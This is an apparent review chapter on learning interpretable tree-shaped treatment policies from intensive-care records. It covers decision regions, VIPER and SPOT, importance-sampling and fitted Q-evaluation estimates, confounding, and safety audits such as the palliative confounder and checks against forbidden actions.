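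The estimated average time to failure, up to a fixed limit, was 1,743 under the new method's regime and 1,509 under ASCL's, with standard errors of 75 and 71. The new regime would also start more people on lamotrigine, which agrees with earlier evidence that lamotrigine fails less often than carbamazepine. Paul and Greiner add that patients whose treatment matched the recommendations did better than the others. That is weaker evidence, because clinicians usually leave the dose alone when a patient is doing well, so a regime that often recommended keeping the dose would match many patients who were going to do well anyway.

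These methods suit problems with a few well-separated decisions. Wang and Tom's tutorial assumes that all patients share the same decision points and that nobody dies or drops out. An intensive-care record with 20 four-hour windows would need 20 trees, each relying on estimates from all the later trees. Few patients in the records would have received the recommended treatment at every remaining step, so the estimates for the earliest trees would come mostly from models.

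### Advising only where clinicians disagree

Clinicians already agree about many hourly decisions in intensive care, so advice about those adds little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, therefore looked for *decision regions*, situations in which similar patients received different treatments.

They used 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III with at least three readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. The records covered up to 72 hours in one-hour steps, with 123 variables. At each step, the options were no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. The method has five steps:

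1. Learn which patients are similar. A random forest picked the 20 variables that best predicted treatment, and clinicians suggested others. Training then gave each variable a weight.
2. Find the decision points. These are time points at which at least two treatments were each common among very similar patients, with at least 20 similar patients receiving each one.
3. Group the decision points into regions. The program starts with one large group and keeps splitting it while patients on different treatments differ too much in their measurements.
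4. Count how often each treatment in each region led to every other region, to survival or to death.
5. Calculate the treatment with the best expected long-term result in each region.

The similarity between two time points x and x′ is

exp(−‖w ⊙ x − w ⊙ x′‖²)

where w holds the weights and ⊙ multiplies each variable by its own weight. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and the team counted two time points as neighbours at 0.95 or above.

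This reduced 102,844 time points with low blood pressure in the training data to 19 regions. With so few regions, Zhang and colleagues could show every recommendation on one chart, next to what clinicians had done. They calculated three policies with different rewards, based on the blood pressure in the next region, the death rate for each region and treatment, and survival at 30 days.

The table shows their estimates on test data, using a score that combines blood pressure and survival. Scores closer to zero are better. The effective sample size is roughly how many patients' worth of information supports each estimate.

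| Policy | Estimated score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Blood-pressure reward | −0.44 | 771 |
| Death-rate reward | −0.48 | 785 |
| Survival reward | −0.30 | 705 |

All three policies scored better than current practice. The effective sample sizes are high because the policies choose only among treatments that clinicians often gave to similar patients. Zhang and colleagues still warn that good estimates do not guarantee that a policy is effective or even safe, and they treat the scores as a reason to inspect the recommendations closely.

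Some of the recommendations made clinical sense. In one region, clinicians tended to give vasopressors even though the patients' blood pressure was only slightly low and their other results were not worrying. Two of the three policies recommended no treatment. In another region, the learned policy recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received a lot of both and needed high levels of oxygen. Clinicians may have held back on fluids there to keep fluid out of the lungs. Zhang and colleagues marked the disagreement for further study.

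The most troubling advice was for regions 17 and 18, which contained the patients with the most severe low blood pressure. The policy based on blood pressure and the one based on death rates both recommended no treatment, while clinicians were split between the options. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the program estimated little benefit from treating these patients because they were likely to do badly regardless of treatment.

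Confounding could produce the same advice. If doctors gave drugs to the sickest patients within each region, untreated patients would look better off. The study's definition of treatment may add to the problem. The study merged consecutive hours in one region into a single visit and labelled the visit "no treatment" only if the patient received nothing throughout. A patient whose pressure recovered within an hour had less time to receive a drug than one who stayed in the region for six hours, so quick recoveries would count in favour of no treatment.

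A clinician reading the tree can see that it recommends leaving the sickest patients untreated, ask why, and reject the recommendation before it reaches a ward. A neural network trained on the same records might have given the same advice, but nobody would have found it by looking at the network.

Zhang and colleagues could not settle such disagreements from the records. They read the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the recommendations and found general plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for particular treatments.

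The method also ignores doses and allows patients on different treatments in the same region to differ by up to one standard deviation in each measurement, which is a large gap for a fair comparison. Readers can see the average patient in each region, but they need a computer to work out which region a new patient belongs to. Zhang and colleagues hope experts can eventually turn the recommendations into guidelines that need no computer at the bedside. A small tree that assigns patients to regions would be one way to do that.

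### Why a tree that matches recorded decisions can still do badly

The fourth route starts from a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states, the actions, the probability of each next state and the reward. Zhang and colleagues' 19 regions form a small one. A researcher can solve such a model or train a neural network on it, then fit an ordinary tree to the resulting pairs of states and actions. A tree that gets most of these pairs right can still be a bad policy, even without the drift described earlier for cloned policies.

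One reason to build trees that recommend treatment instead of copying it is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose one tree matches a good policy in 19 of 20 time windows but fails to start treatment when the patient goes into septic shock. Another matches it in only 14 windows, but its six errors are small differences in fluids. The first tree is far more dangerous, even though its accuracy is 95% and the second's is 70%.

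Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove that this gap can be extreme. They construct a task in which one policy earns no reward, even though the share of steps where it departs from the best policy shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. Another policy earns almost the full reward despite departing from the best one at a fixed share of steps.

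The other reason is that a small tree must give the same recommendation for many different patient states. Suppose a leaf for patients with high lactate contains 70% early cases and 30% late cases. A drug helps the early cases by 10 points and harms the late ones by 15. The average gain is 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 points, so the leaf should recommend the drug. Now suppose a change elsewhere in the tree means that patients are treated earlier, and fewer early cases reach this leaf. If the leaf now contains 40% early and 60% late cases, the drug does 5 points of harm on average, and the leaf should no longer recommend it, even though the drug affects each patient as it did before.

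*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) shows that the best tree can depend on the patient's starting condition and may even need to use the history. Neither is true of the best unrestricted policy in a standard Markov decision process.

### Copying a neural policy with VIPER

Bastani and colleagues deal with the unequal cost of mistakes in a method called VIPER. It trains a tree to copy a neural network, the teacher, and gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly:

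weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) for any action a

V(s) is the expected total reward if the teacher acts from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the first action is a and the teacher acts after that. At a routine time step, the best action might lead to a score of 90 and the worst to 89, which gives a weight of 1. In septic shock, the scores might be 70 and 30, which gives a weight of 40.

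VIPER then follows DAgger, the cycle of acting, labelling and retraining described earlier, with the teacher as the expert. In each round, it samples a training set in which states with high weights appear more often and fits a CART tree to that set. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best.

VIPER's trees did as well as the neural networks they copied on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, playing the video game Pong, and playing a simplified version of Pong. But the trees could have hundreds of nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through trees that deep, even though every decision follows an explicit rule.

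Like DAgger, VIPER would need a realistic simulator in medicine. It also depends on the teacher's Q-values, and a teacher trained on hospital records estimates these from the same confounded data that every other method uses.

### Optimising the tree directly

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees did not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. The paper's method, OMDT, searches for the best tree of a limited size by solving one large optimisation problem, but solving it becomes very slow when there are many states.

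*SPOT* breaks the problem into rounds. Each round starts with the current tree and calculates V(s), the expected future reward from each state under that tree. It then searches for the tree π that maximises

Σₛ Φ(s) · [r(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, P is the probability of each next state, γ is the discount factor and Φ(s) reflects how often the current tree leads to state s. The search covers which measurement each gate tests, its threshold and the action at each leaf. It discards whole families of trees once it can show that none of them could beat the best tree found so far.

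The weights Φ address the problem of shared leaves by letting common states count for more than rare ones. But in its experiments, *SPOT* set all the weights to 1 for simplicity, so a state that patients almost never reach would count as much as a common one.

The team tested trees with three levels of gates on nine standard problems, including a predator-and-prey game and several computer-network protocols. Given an hour of computing time each, *SPOT* did better than OMDT on five problems and worse on four. When *SPOT* started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five, worse on three and tied on one. Some percentage gains, such as 1,202% on one network problem, are very large only because OMDT's score there was close to zero. In the predator-and-prey game, eight short rules covered all 625 states.

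Hospital data would be much harder. The largest test problem had 7,958 states, while dividing each of the eight measurements in the antibiotic task into five levels would give 390,625 possible states, even without any history. The search would also have to rely on estimated probabilities of moving between these states, and any errors in them would affect the tree. A summary like Zhang and colleagues' 19 regions would be small enough, but any confounding in the estimated effects would carry over into the tree.

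### No trials in patients

Published trials in which clinicians used any of these four kinds of recommendation to treat patients are hard to find. Matsson and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and the finger-amputation study all used past records. SANAD was a real trial, but it compared drugs and did not test Paul and Greiner's regime. The tests of VIPER and *SPOT* did not involve medicine. The closest medical use of the fourth route is in the ventilator paper, which calculated tree-shaped guidelines for allocating ventilators to people with COVID-19.

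For a decision such as starting antibiotics, the majority rule would be the easiest of the four to test in a first trial, because it would never recommend a treatment that clinicians rarely give to similar patients and does not depend on an estimate of the drug's effect. However, it cannot recommend a better treatment that most clinicians overlook.

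## Estimating from past records whether a policy would help

Before a hospital tries a new policy on patients, it needs some reason to expect a benefit, which usually comes from past records. In 45 of the 50 offline reinforcement learning studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, researchers evaluated their policies using only past records.

A tree's agreement with clinicians does not show that using it would benefit patients. A tree that matched every recorded decision would lead to the same outcomes as current practice. A tree that matched 80% of them could lead to better or worse outcomes, depending on how patients would fare under the 20% of decisions that differ. The records do not show this directly, because those patients got a different treatment.

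Better outcomes among patients whose doctors happened to follow the policy also don't prove that the policy would help. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026), a study of a learned policy for herbal prescriptions, reports a link between following the policy and remission, but warns that these patients may simply have been better managed in other ways.

### Reweighting past patients

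*Importance sampling* estimates a target policy's results by giving more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the policy would have been likely to choose. The probability of a patient's whole record is a product of three kinds of terms: the chance of the starting state, the chance of each action given the state, and the chance of each next state given the state and action. Only the action terms depend on who makes the decisions. If π is the target policy and μ is the behaviour policy, everything else cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

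w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / μ(a_T | s_T)]

This ratio is the patient's weight. Multiplying each patient's outcome R by w and averaging over the n patients in the records gives an estimate of the average outcome under the target policy:

(w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ) / n

On average, this estimate is correct if the weights are correct, but a few large weights can make it wildly inaccurate. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

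(w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The result is now a weighted average, so it cannot fall outside the range of real outcomes, but it has some bias in small samples. If only one patient has a weight above zero, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's outcome.

Suppose a policy recommends one action at each of six time steps, and clinicians take that action with probability 0.5 each time. A patient whose treatment matches the policy at every step has a weight of (1/0.5)⁶ = 64. On average, only one patient in 64 matches at every step, and that patient stands in for the other 63. A patient whose treatment departs from the policy even once has a weight of zero.

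### How many patients support the estimate

The *effective sample size* measures how evenly the weights are spread:

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight. Suppose the records contain four patients. The first patient's treatment matches the policy at all six steps, giving a weight of 64. The second patient's treatment matches at both steps before the patient leaves intensive care, giving a weight of 4. The other two patients' treatment departs from the policy, so their weights are 0. The effective sample size is 68² / (64² + 4²) = 4,624 / 4,112, or about 1.1.

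If survival scores +100 and death scores −100, and the first patient died while the second survived, the weighted estimate is −88, or 6% survival. If their outcomes were reversed, it would be +88, or 94% survival. The unweighted estimate would be −1,500 in the first case and +1,500 in the second, both outside the possible range of −100 to +100.

The 2019 *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* explains that the effective sample size depends on the policy being evaluated. The same records can give a precise estimate for a policy close to current practice and almost no information about an unusual one, so the number of patients in the database is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

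### Estimates for sepsis and arthritis

The previous section gave some of the values Matsson and colleagues estimated for policies based on clinicians' most common treatments. The effective sample sizes indicate which of these estimates are reliable enough to consider. For sepsis, each of the 50 random splits left about 2,297 of the 11,482 patients for testing, most of whom had six four-hour time steps. The table also includes four reinforcement-learning policies trained on the same data.

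| Sepsis policy | Estimated value | Middle half of the 50 estimates | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8 to 82.9 | 64 |
| Any of the two most common | 74.6 | 72.0 to 79.4 | 278 |
| Any of the three most common | 75.1 | 73.7 to 76.6 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 68.5 to 95.5 | 7 |
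| Q-learning on grouped states | 86.0 | 80.3 to 92.3 | 14 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 70.9 to 98.9 | 2 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 76.3 to 88.2 | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 34.4 to 85.2 | 7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 1.6 |

The random policy has the highest estimated value and the smallest effective sample size, and the two are connected. About 86% of these patients survived, so an estimate that depends on one or two of them will usually be close to 100. Matsson and colleagues describe the values as averages, but 97.9 can't be one and is probably a median. A quarter of the scores are 59.7 or lower and none can exceed 100, so their average can't be more than 90.

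The same effect could explain the high values for three of the four reinforcement-learning policies. These policies may be good, but 2 to 19 patients are too few to establish that.

Allowing clinicians to choose among three treatments raises the effective sample size from 64 to 629. It also makes the policy more like current practice, which limits how much the policy can change. The policy's estimated lead of 3.5 points over current practice corresponds to less than two percentage points of survival. The middle half of its estimates lies above the middle half for current practice. If the estimates follow a bell curve, however, a 95% range would be almost three times as wide, running from about 71 to 79, and would include the value for current practice. Comparing the policy with current practice within each split would be a more sensitive test.

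The arthritis results are more convincing. On average, 779 patients were available for each test, and the most-common-treatment policy had an effective sample size of 406. The middle half of its estimates ran from 0.4 to 0.8, well above the −1.1 for current practice. The reinforcement-learning policies had effective sample sizes of 3 to 7. In a similar arthritis example, Matsson adjusted a learned policy to give every treatment at least a 1% chance of being chosen, but this only raised the effective sample size from 3 to 5.

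Matsson and colleagues also tested policies that switch arthritis drugs more often than clinicians do. Raising the probability of a switch by up to 50 percentage points lowered estimated disease activity in most versions. But the estimates became much less certain, because changing even one number in a readable policy can move it beyond what the data support.

### The assumptions behind the weights

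Importance sampling depends on three main assumptions:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** This assumption, described earlier, must hold at every time step.
- **Overlap.** Clinicians must sometimes choose every action that the target policy might choose in the same situation.
- **Correct probabilities.** The model of the behaviour policy must give the right probability for each recorded action, using a state that keeps everything relevant from the patient's history.

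Errors in the probabilities multiply over time. If the model in the six-step example estimated 0.4 instead of 0.5 at each step, the matching patient's weight would be 244 instead of 64. A model that ranks actions well can still give poor weights. In arthritis, the previous treatment alone strongly predicts the next one, but when Matsson estimated the probabilities from it alone, the inverse products that form the weights grew much faster than with the full history.

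The choice of state also affects which policy a program learns. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, grouped the measurements of patients with sepsis into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy from them. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, the match fell to 14%. An estimate for one of these policies is therefore little evidence about the others, even though they all came from the same patients.

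### What a tree makes visible

With a tree as the model of clinicians' behaviour, a reader can check overlap leaf by leaf. Suppose one leaf contains 200 time steps:

| Treatment | Times clinicians chose it | Probability | Factor in the weight if the policy always chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60% | 1.7 |
| B | 76 | 38% | 2.6 |
| C | 4 | 2% | 50 |

A policy that recommends C here relies on four examples, each of which multiplies a patient's weight by 50. A clinician can see this without statistics and ask why those four patients were treated differently. The gates on the path to the leaf show which measurements the model used. If doctors usually consider something missing from the path, the comparison may be confounded.

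Leaves can also make overlap look better than it is. A leaf might show a 10% chance of a drug because half of its patients have a 20% chance and the other half never get it. Even when overlap looks adequate at each step, few patients may have treatment that matches the policy over a whole stay. If clinicians choose the recommended treatment 60% of the time at each step, only about 5% of patients will match the policy at all six steps.

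Matsson used a related approach to examine the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy described earlier. A neural network learned ten typical patient situations from the records, and at the start of treatment every patient resembled one of the same two. In one of these, the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more aggressively than doctors did, and the estimated benefit for those patients was less certain. A hospital could break down an estimate by the leaves of a decision tree in the same way, to see whether an overall gain came from well-supported decisions or from a few rare ones.

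### Fitted Q-evaluation

Importance sampling discards most patients when the target policy differs from practice. *Fitted Q-evaluation* uses all of them by predicting what would have happened under the policy. It works backwards through the time steps:

1. At the last step, fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the state and the action.
2. At the step before, add the immediate reward to the predicted value of the next state, assuming the target policy acts from there on.
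3. Fit a new regression to these totals, and continue back to the first step.
4. Average the predictions for all patients, with the first action chosen by the target policy.

In step 2, the regression's target is

r + γ Σₐ π(a | s′) Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the next state and Q(s′, a) is the value already estimated for action a there. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value at this point, whereas fitted Q-evaluation uses the value of whatever the target policy would do.

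A learned policy tends to choose actions whose values the program has overestimated, so judging the policy by the same Q-values that produced it repeats the error. In about 450 training runs on stroke records, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found that these Q-values gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

Fitted Q-evaluation has no large weights, so its estimates vary less. But where clinicians rarely chose an action, the regression extrapolates its effect from other patients, and the final estimate doesn't show that this happened. Any distortion in the records, such as the effects of binning that Frost and colleagues found in their simulated trial, also carries over to the estimate. Researchers can measure such errors in a simulator, where they can run the policy to find its true value. *EpiCare*, a simulated benchmark for treatment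 over repeated visits, includes tests of five common off-policy methods.

### Doubly robust estimates

The previous section described a *doubly robust* estimate for a single decision, which starts with a prediction and uses treatment probabilities to correct it. For a series of decisions, the estimate D at each step is

D = V̂(s) + ρ · [r + γD′ − Q̂(s, a)]

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions, ρ is π(a | s)/μ(a | s) for that step, and D′ is the estimate for the next step, or 0 if there is no next step.

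The method still works if either the predictions or the treatment probabilities are right. But over many steps it multiplies the corrections together, which brings back the problem of large weights.

Gottesman and colleagues tested methods for estimating a policy's value from past records, using 50 random splits of data on 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. Unweighted estimates, including the doubly robust one, varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible −100 to 100. Weighted versions gave plausible values. The weighted doubly robust method seemed to favour the learned policy over the doctors' decisions, but that advantage disappeared with a weighted method that used no predictive model.

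The model's estimate of 70 for the learned policy's value was probably too high. Because the team discounted later rewards, doctors' care had a value of about 30, and saving every patient without shortening their stays would have given a value of about 50. Reaching 70 would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall by about half.

*Per-decision importance sampling* weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point. This helps when rewards arrive throughout treatment, as with glucose control, but does little for sepsis when the only reward is survival at the end.

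### When a large sample gives the wrong answer

Effective sample size measures random error, not confounding. In the previous section's example of unrecorded mottled skin, a policy of withholding vasopressors would match 80 of the 200 patients in the leaf, each with the same weight, so its effective sample size would be 80, which is adequate. The estimate would still show a gain from a policy that lowers survival. Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates would be wrong in the same way, because they use the same records.

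*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) lists control of the source of infection, decisions about antimicrobial drugs and clinicians' judgement among the factors its data may not fully capture. The policy came from conservative Q-learning, which avoids overestimating the value of rare treatments, but the paper acknowledges that this does not remove confounding.

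The problems caused by rare treatments and confounding can also combine. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, nearly all such patients were treated aggressively and many died, so the program chose an option that doctors had hardly ever tried. Zhang and colleagues' decision regions produced similar advice. In another experiment, a program that could only decide when to intubate chose intubation much more often than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when the team added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

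One way to examine unmeasured confounding is to calculate the *E-value*, a risk ratio that shows how strong the confounding would have to be to explain the result. An E-value of 2 means that a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome by a risk ratio of at least 2 each. Someone with clinical knowledge still has to judge whether such a factor is likely to exist.

### A gain that disappeared in stroke care

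Rhee's study shows how an apparent benefit can pass several checks and still be unreliable. It used a Korean registry to learn a policy for choosing drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients, six treatment options and two decisions, one during acute care and one at discharge. The reward was based mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

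Importance sampling was not usable, because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the data. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation:

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability compared with the level predicted at admission | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
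| Disability and early deterioration, both compared with predictions | 0.0025 | 0.291 |

The second result's E-value of 18 is weaker evidence against hidden confounding than it looks, because Rhee calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error, which partly reflects the amount of data. The p-value was also calculated as if 15 overlapping evaluations were independent. One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even at face value, the gain of 0.0101 is only about 6% of a point.

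In the last two rows, Rhee subtracted a separate model's prediction based on the patient's condition at admission, and the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same happened with disability after one year, where the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The reward reflects how sick patients were at the start as well as how well the treatment worked, a problem Rhee calls *reward-embedded confounding*.

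That explanation is incomplete. A prediction made at admission is the same whichever policy treats the patient, so subtracting it lowers the value of both policies equally and leaves the true difference between them unchanged. If the estimated difference changes, the evaluation probably failed to separate severity from treatment. The learned policy also changed with the reward, since its effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5%. A better test would keep the policy fixed and change only the reward used to evaluate it. The subtraction is still a useful check, because it should not change an accurate estimate of a fixed policy's advantage over another.

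Rhee proposes a six-step checklist: confirm the result with fitted Q-evaluation, require an effective sample size of at least 10% of the data, test for hidden confounding, remove baseline severity from the reward, compare with methods outside reinforcement learning, and check subgroups. Rhee examined three prominent papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, and none reported the first two checks. This criticism is a little harsh on the AI Clinician paper, which appeared in 2018, a year before the paper usually cited for fitted Q-evaluation.

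The 10% threshold is also only a rough guide, because 10% of a small database could still be a handful of patients. Matsson and colleagues' most-common-treatment policy would meet the threshold for arthritis, at 52%, but not for sepsis, at 3%. Their sepsis policy that allows three treatments would meet it, at 27%.

### Changing the reward or the estimator

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations of sepsis policies on MIMIC-III. They varied the estimator, the patient group and the reward, which used survival either alone or with one of two measures of illness severity. The ranking of the methods changed with these choices, and random treatment sometimes scored higher than reinforcement learning. They recommend always including simple comparisons, such as random doses, no drugs, maximum doses and a model that copies clinicians, because an evaluation that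 scores an obviously bad policy above doctors is faulty.

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) examined ventilator settings for people with COVID-19. They trained 69,120 models on 1,118 intensive-care admissions and evaluated each with and without a safety restriction, which gave 138,240 policies. The reward combined short-term goals, such as better oxygen levels, with final outcomes that included death and length of stay. At first, 17,182 policies did well, but 44% of those did poorly when the team changed the relative weight of the short-term goals and final outcomes.

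A policy that does well under only one weighting of the reward is a poor candidate for a trial, because clinicians would not agree on the exact weights. Doing well under several weightings is still limited evidence that a policy would help. With so many candidates and so few admissions, some policies will score well by luck, and each new weighting is tested on the same patients.

### How researchers have responded

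Researchers have mostly responded to these criticisms by changing their methods rather than defending the old estimates. Matsson and colleagues keep the policy close to clinicians' common choices so that it can be evaluated from the records. They also follow Luo and colleagues in excluding patients with inconsistent records, and include a random policy for comparison. Roggeveen and colleagues' restriction lets a policy change each ventilator setting by only one level at a time. This prevents sudden changes, but it does not guarantee that clinicians often made the recommended change in similar patients.

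Repeating an analysis on different splits of the data makes the results depend less on chance, but it can't correct for confounders missing from the records. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) uses several splits to choose a policy's settings because earlier work found that the results could depend on a single split. The learned policy had a better estimated outcome than clinicians' care, but according to the paper, it still needs a prospective test.

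*Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a 2026 review of decisions about devices that support the heart, recommends that every estimated value be reported with its effective sample size, and that a policy give no advice where clinicians' past decisions provide too little data. The review presents both as general principles that nobody has yet tested for these devices. The second would be simple to carry out in a tree. A leaf with only four examples of the recommended treatment could display "too few similar patients" and leave the decision to the clinician.

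## Testing and verifying a policy before patients are exposed to it

A policy's estimated performance on past records is an average over many patients, so it can look good even if the policy makes a dangerous recommendation in one kind of situation. To find such recommendations before clinicians use the policy, researchers can change a patient's recorded measurements and check what the policy then recommends, or calculate every recommendation it could give.

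### Copying the end of treatment

Doctors usually raise the dose of vasopressors when septic shock gets worse, but they often stop these drugs when a patient is dying and the goal of care changes from cure to comfort. Lactate tends to be very high by then, so a high lactate can coincide with a falling dose in the records. Ren and Liao (2026) call this the *palliative confounder* in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. The data usually contain no label for the goal of care. Ren and Liao cite a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%.

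A model that copies such records can learn to give less treatment as lactate rises. Ren and Liao tested two models for this fault. Both are transformers, the type of neural network used in modern language models, and set doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III.

The first, MedDT, copies clinicians' doses and receives the patient's earlier doses as inputs. The second, HCT-RL, receives only the patient's measurements. It combines copying with conservative Q-learning and gives less weight to actions that are common among similar patients.

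| Test on MIMIC-III | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error in copying doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value from fitted Q-evaluation | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Audit 1: change in treatment after random changes to creatinine | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Audit 2: correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Audit 3: extra response to low blood pressure when other signs are also bad | About zero | Positive |

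On the two standard measures, MedDT looks better or about as good. The audits point the other way.

The first audit adds random noise only to creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Ren and Liao count a small change in treatment as good, because creatinine should not drive decisions about blood pressure. This is the weakest of the three audits, because a policy that gave every patient the same dose would get a perfect score. It would also mark down a policy for giving less fluid to a patient whose kidneys are failing, which a doctor might have good reason to do.

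The second audit tests 15 lactate values, from very low to very high, setting each one at all six time steps in the model's input. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment, so treatment should increase as lactate rises. With HCT-RL, treatment rose steadily, by about 10% overall. With MedDT, it fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and recovered only partly at the highest values. The audit measured fluids and vasopressors together, so it does not show which of the two MedDT reduced.

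The third audit lowers blood pressure, either alone or while heart rate and lactate rise, as in worsening shock. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three changed, while MedDT's response was nearly the same in both versions. On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, MedDT gave lower doses when the other signs also worsened than when only blood pressure fell. Ren and Liao did not report the lactate audit on MIMIC-IV.

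These results are good evidence that a model can score well and still respond in the wrong direction, but weaker evidence about the cause. Without labels for comfort care, nobody can confirm that MedDT learned the fault from dying patients. A direct test would be to identify patients receiving comfort care from their notes, remove them and retrain the model. The two models also differ in inputs, training and use of value estimates, so comparing them cannot show which difference protected HCT-RL. The second and third audits each used a single training run per model.

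### The same fault in a leaf

An ordinary tree can learn the same fault. In this invented example, a tree trained to imitate clinicians' decisions has a leaf for time steps with mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg and lactate above 8 mmol/L.

| Goal of care (not recorded) | Time steps | Doctors lowered or stopped the vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Comfort | 60 | 57 (95%) |
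| Whole leaf | 100 | 61 (61%) |

The leaf's rule is to lower the vasopressor. For new patients on full treatment, doctors did the opposite 90% of the time. An intensive-care doctor reading "pressure below 65, lactate above 8: lower the vasopressor" would probably object at once.

The fault is harder to spot if fewer of the patients were dying. With 40 comfort-care time steps out of 100, doctors would have lowered the drug in 44% of cases, and the leaf would recommend keeping or raising it. That action would look sensible, and only the oddly high probability of lowering the drug would reveal the problem. This is a reason to show reviewers the probabilities in each leaf as well as the chosen action.

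The tree in this example uses no earlier doses, although Ren and Liao blame MedDT's use of them. Including them might even help, because a gate that tests whether the dose is already falling could separate many of the dying patients from the rest.

Other faults come from the reward. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) found that a policy trained only to reduce pain chose actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge. Policies also trained to account for survival were associated with lower mortality.

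Reading individual records can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), researchers looked for patients whose simulated results under a learned sepsis policy were much better than their real ones, and clinicians then read those patients' medical notes. One patient showed signs of fluid on the lungs about 12 hours into intensive care and had an uneventful stay afterward. The policy recommended restarting larger doses of fluids and vasopressors, which would probably have made the fluid buildup worse.

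### Listing every forbidden case

An audit covers only the cases that someone chooses to test. A tree of single-variable thresholds can be checked completely, because the path to each leaf sets a range for each measurement, and together these ranges form a *box*. If a dangerous situation is also written as a box, a program can list every overlap between that box and a leaf whose action is forbidden in that situation. Two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap for every measurement.

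Clinicians have to define the forbidden actions. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four for the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy described earlier. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates whether a patient needs fluid.

| Forbidden action | Situation | How often clinicians did it in that situation |
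|---|---|---|
| No vasopressors and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Arterial pressure below 55 | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressors | Arterial pressure above 95 | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| No fluids | Arterial pressure 55 or lower, venous pressure 5 or lower | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Maximum fluids | Arterial pressure 75 or higher, venous pressure 15 or higher, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

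Suppose a hospital wants to check a hypothetical decision tree for giving fluids against the third row. The tree first tests whether arterial pressure is below 60 and, if so, whether venous pressure is above 4.

| Leaf | Arterial pressure | Venous pressure | Action | Overlap with the dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 60 | 4 or lower | Fluids | Irrelevant, because the action is allowed |
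| 2 | Below 60 | Above 4 | No fluids | Arterial 55 or lower, venous above 4 and up to 5 |
| 3 | 60 or higher | Any | No fluids | None |

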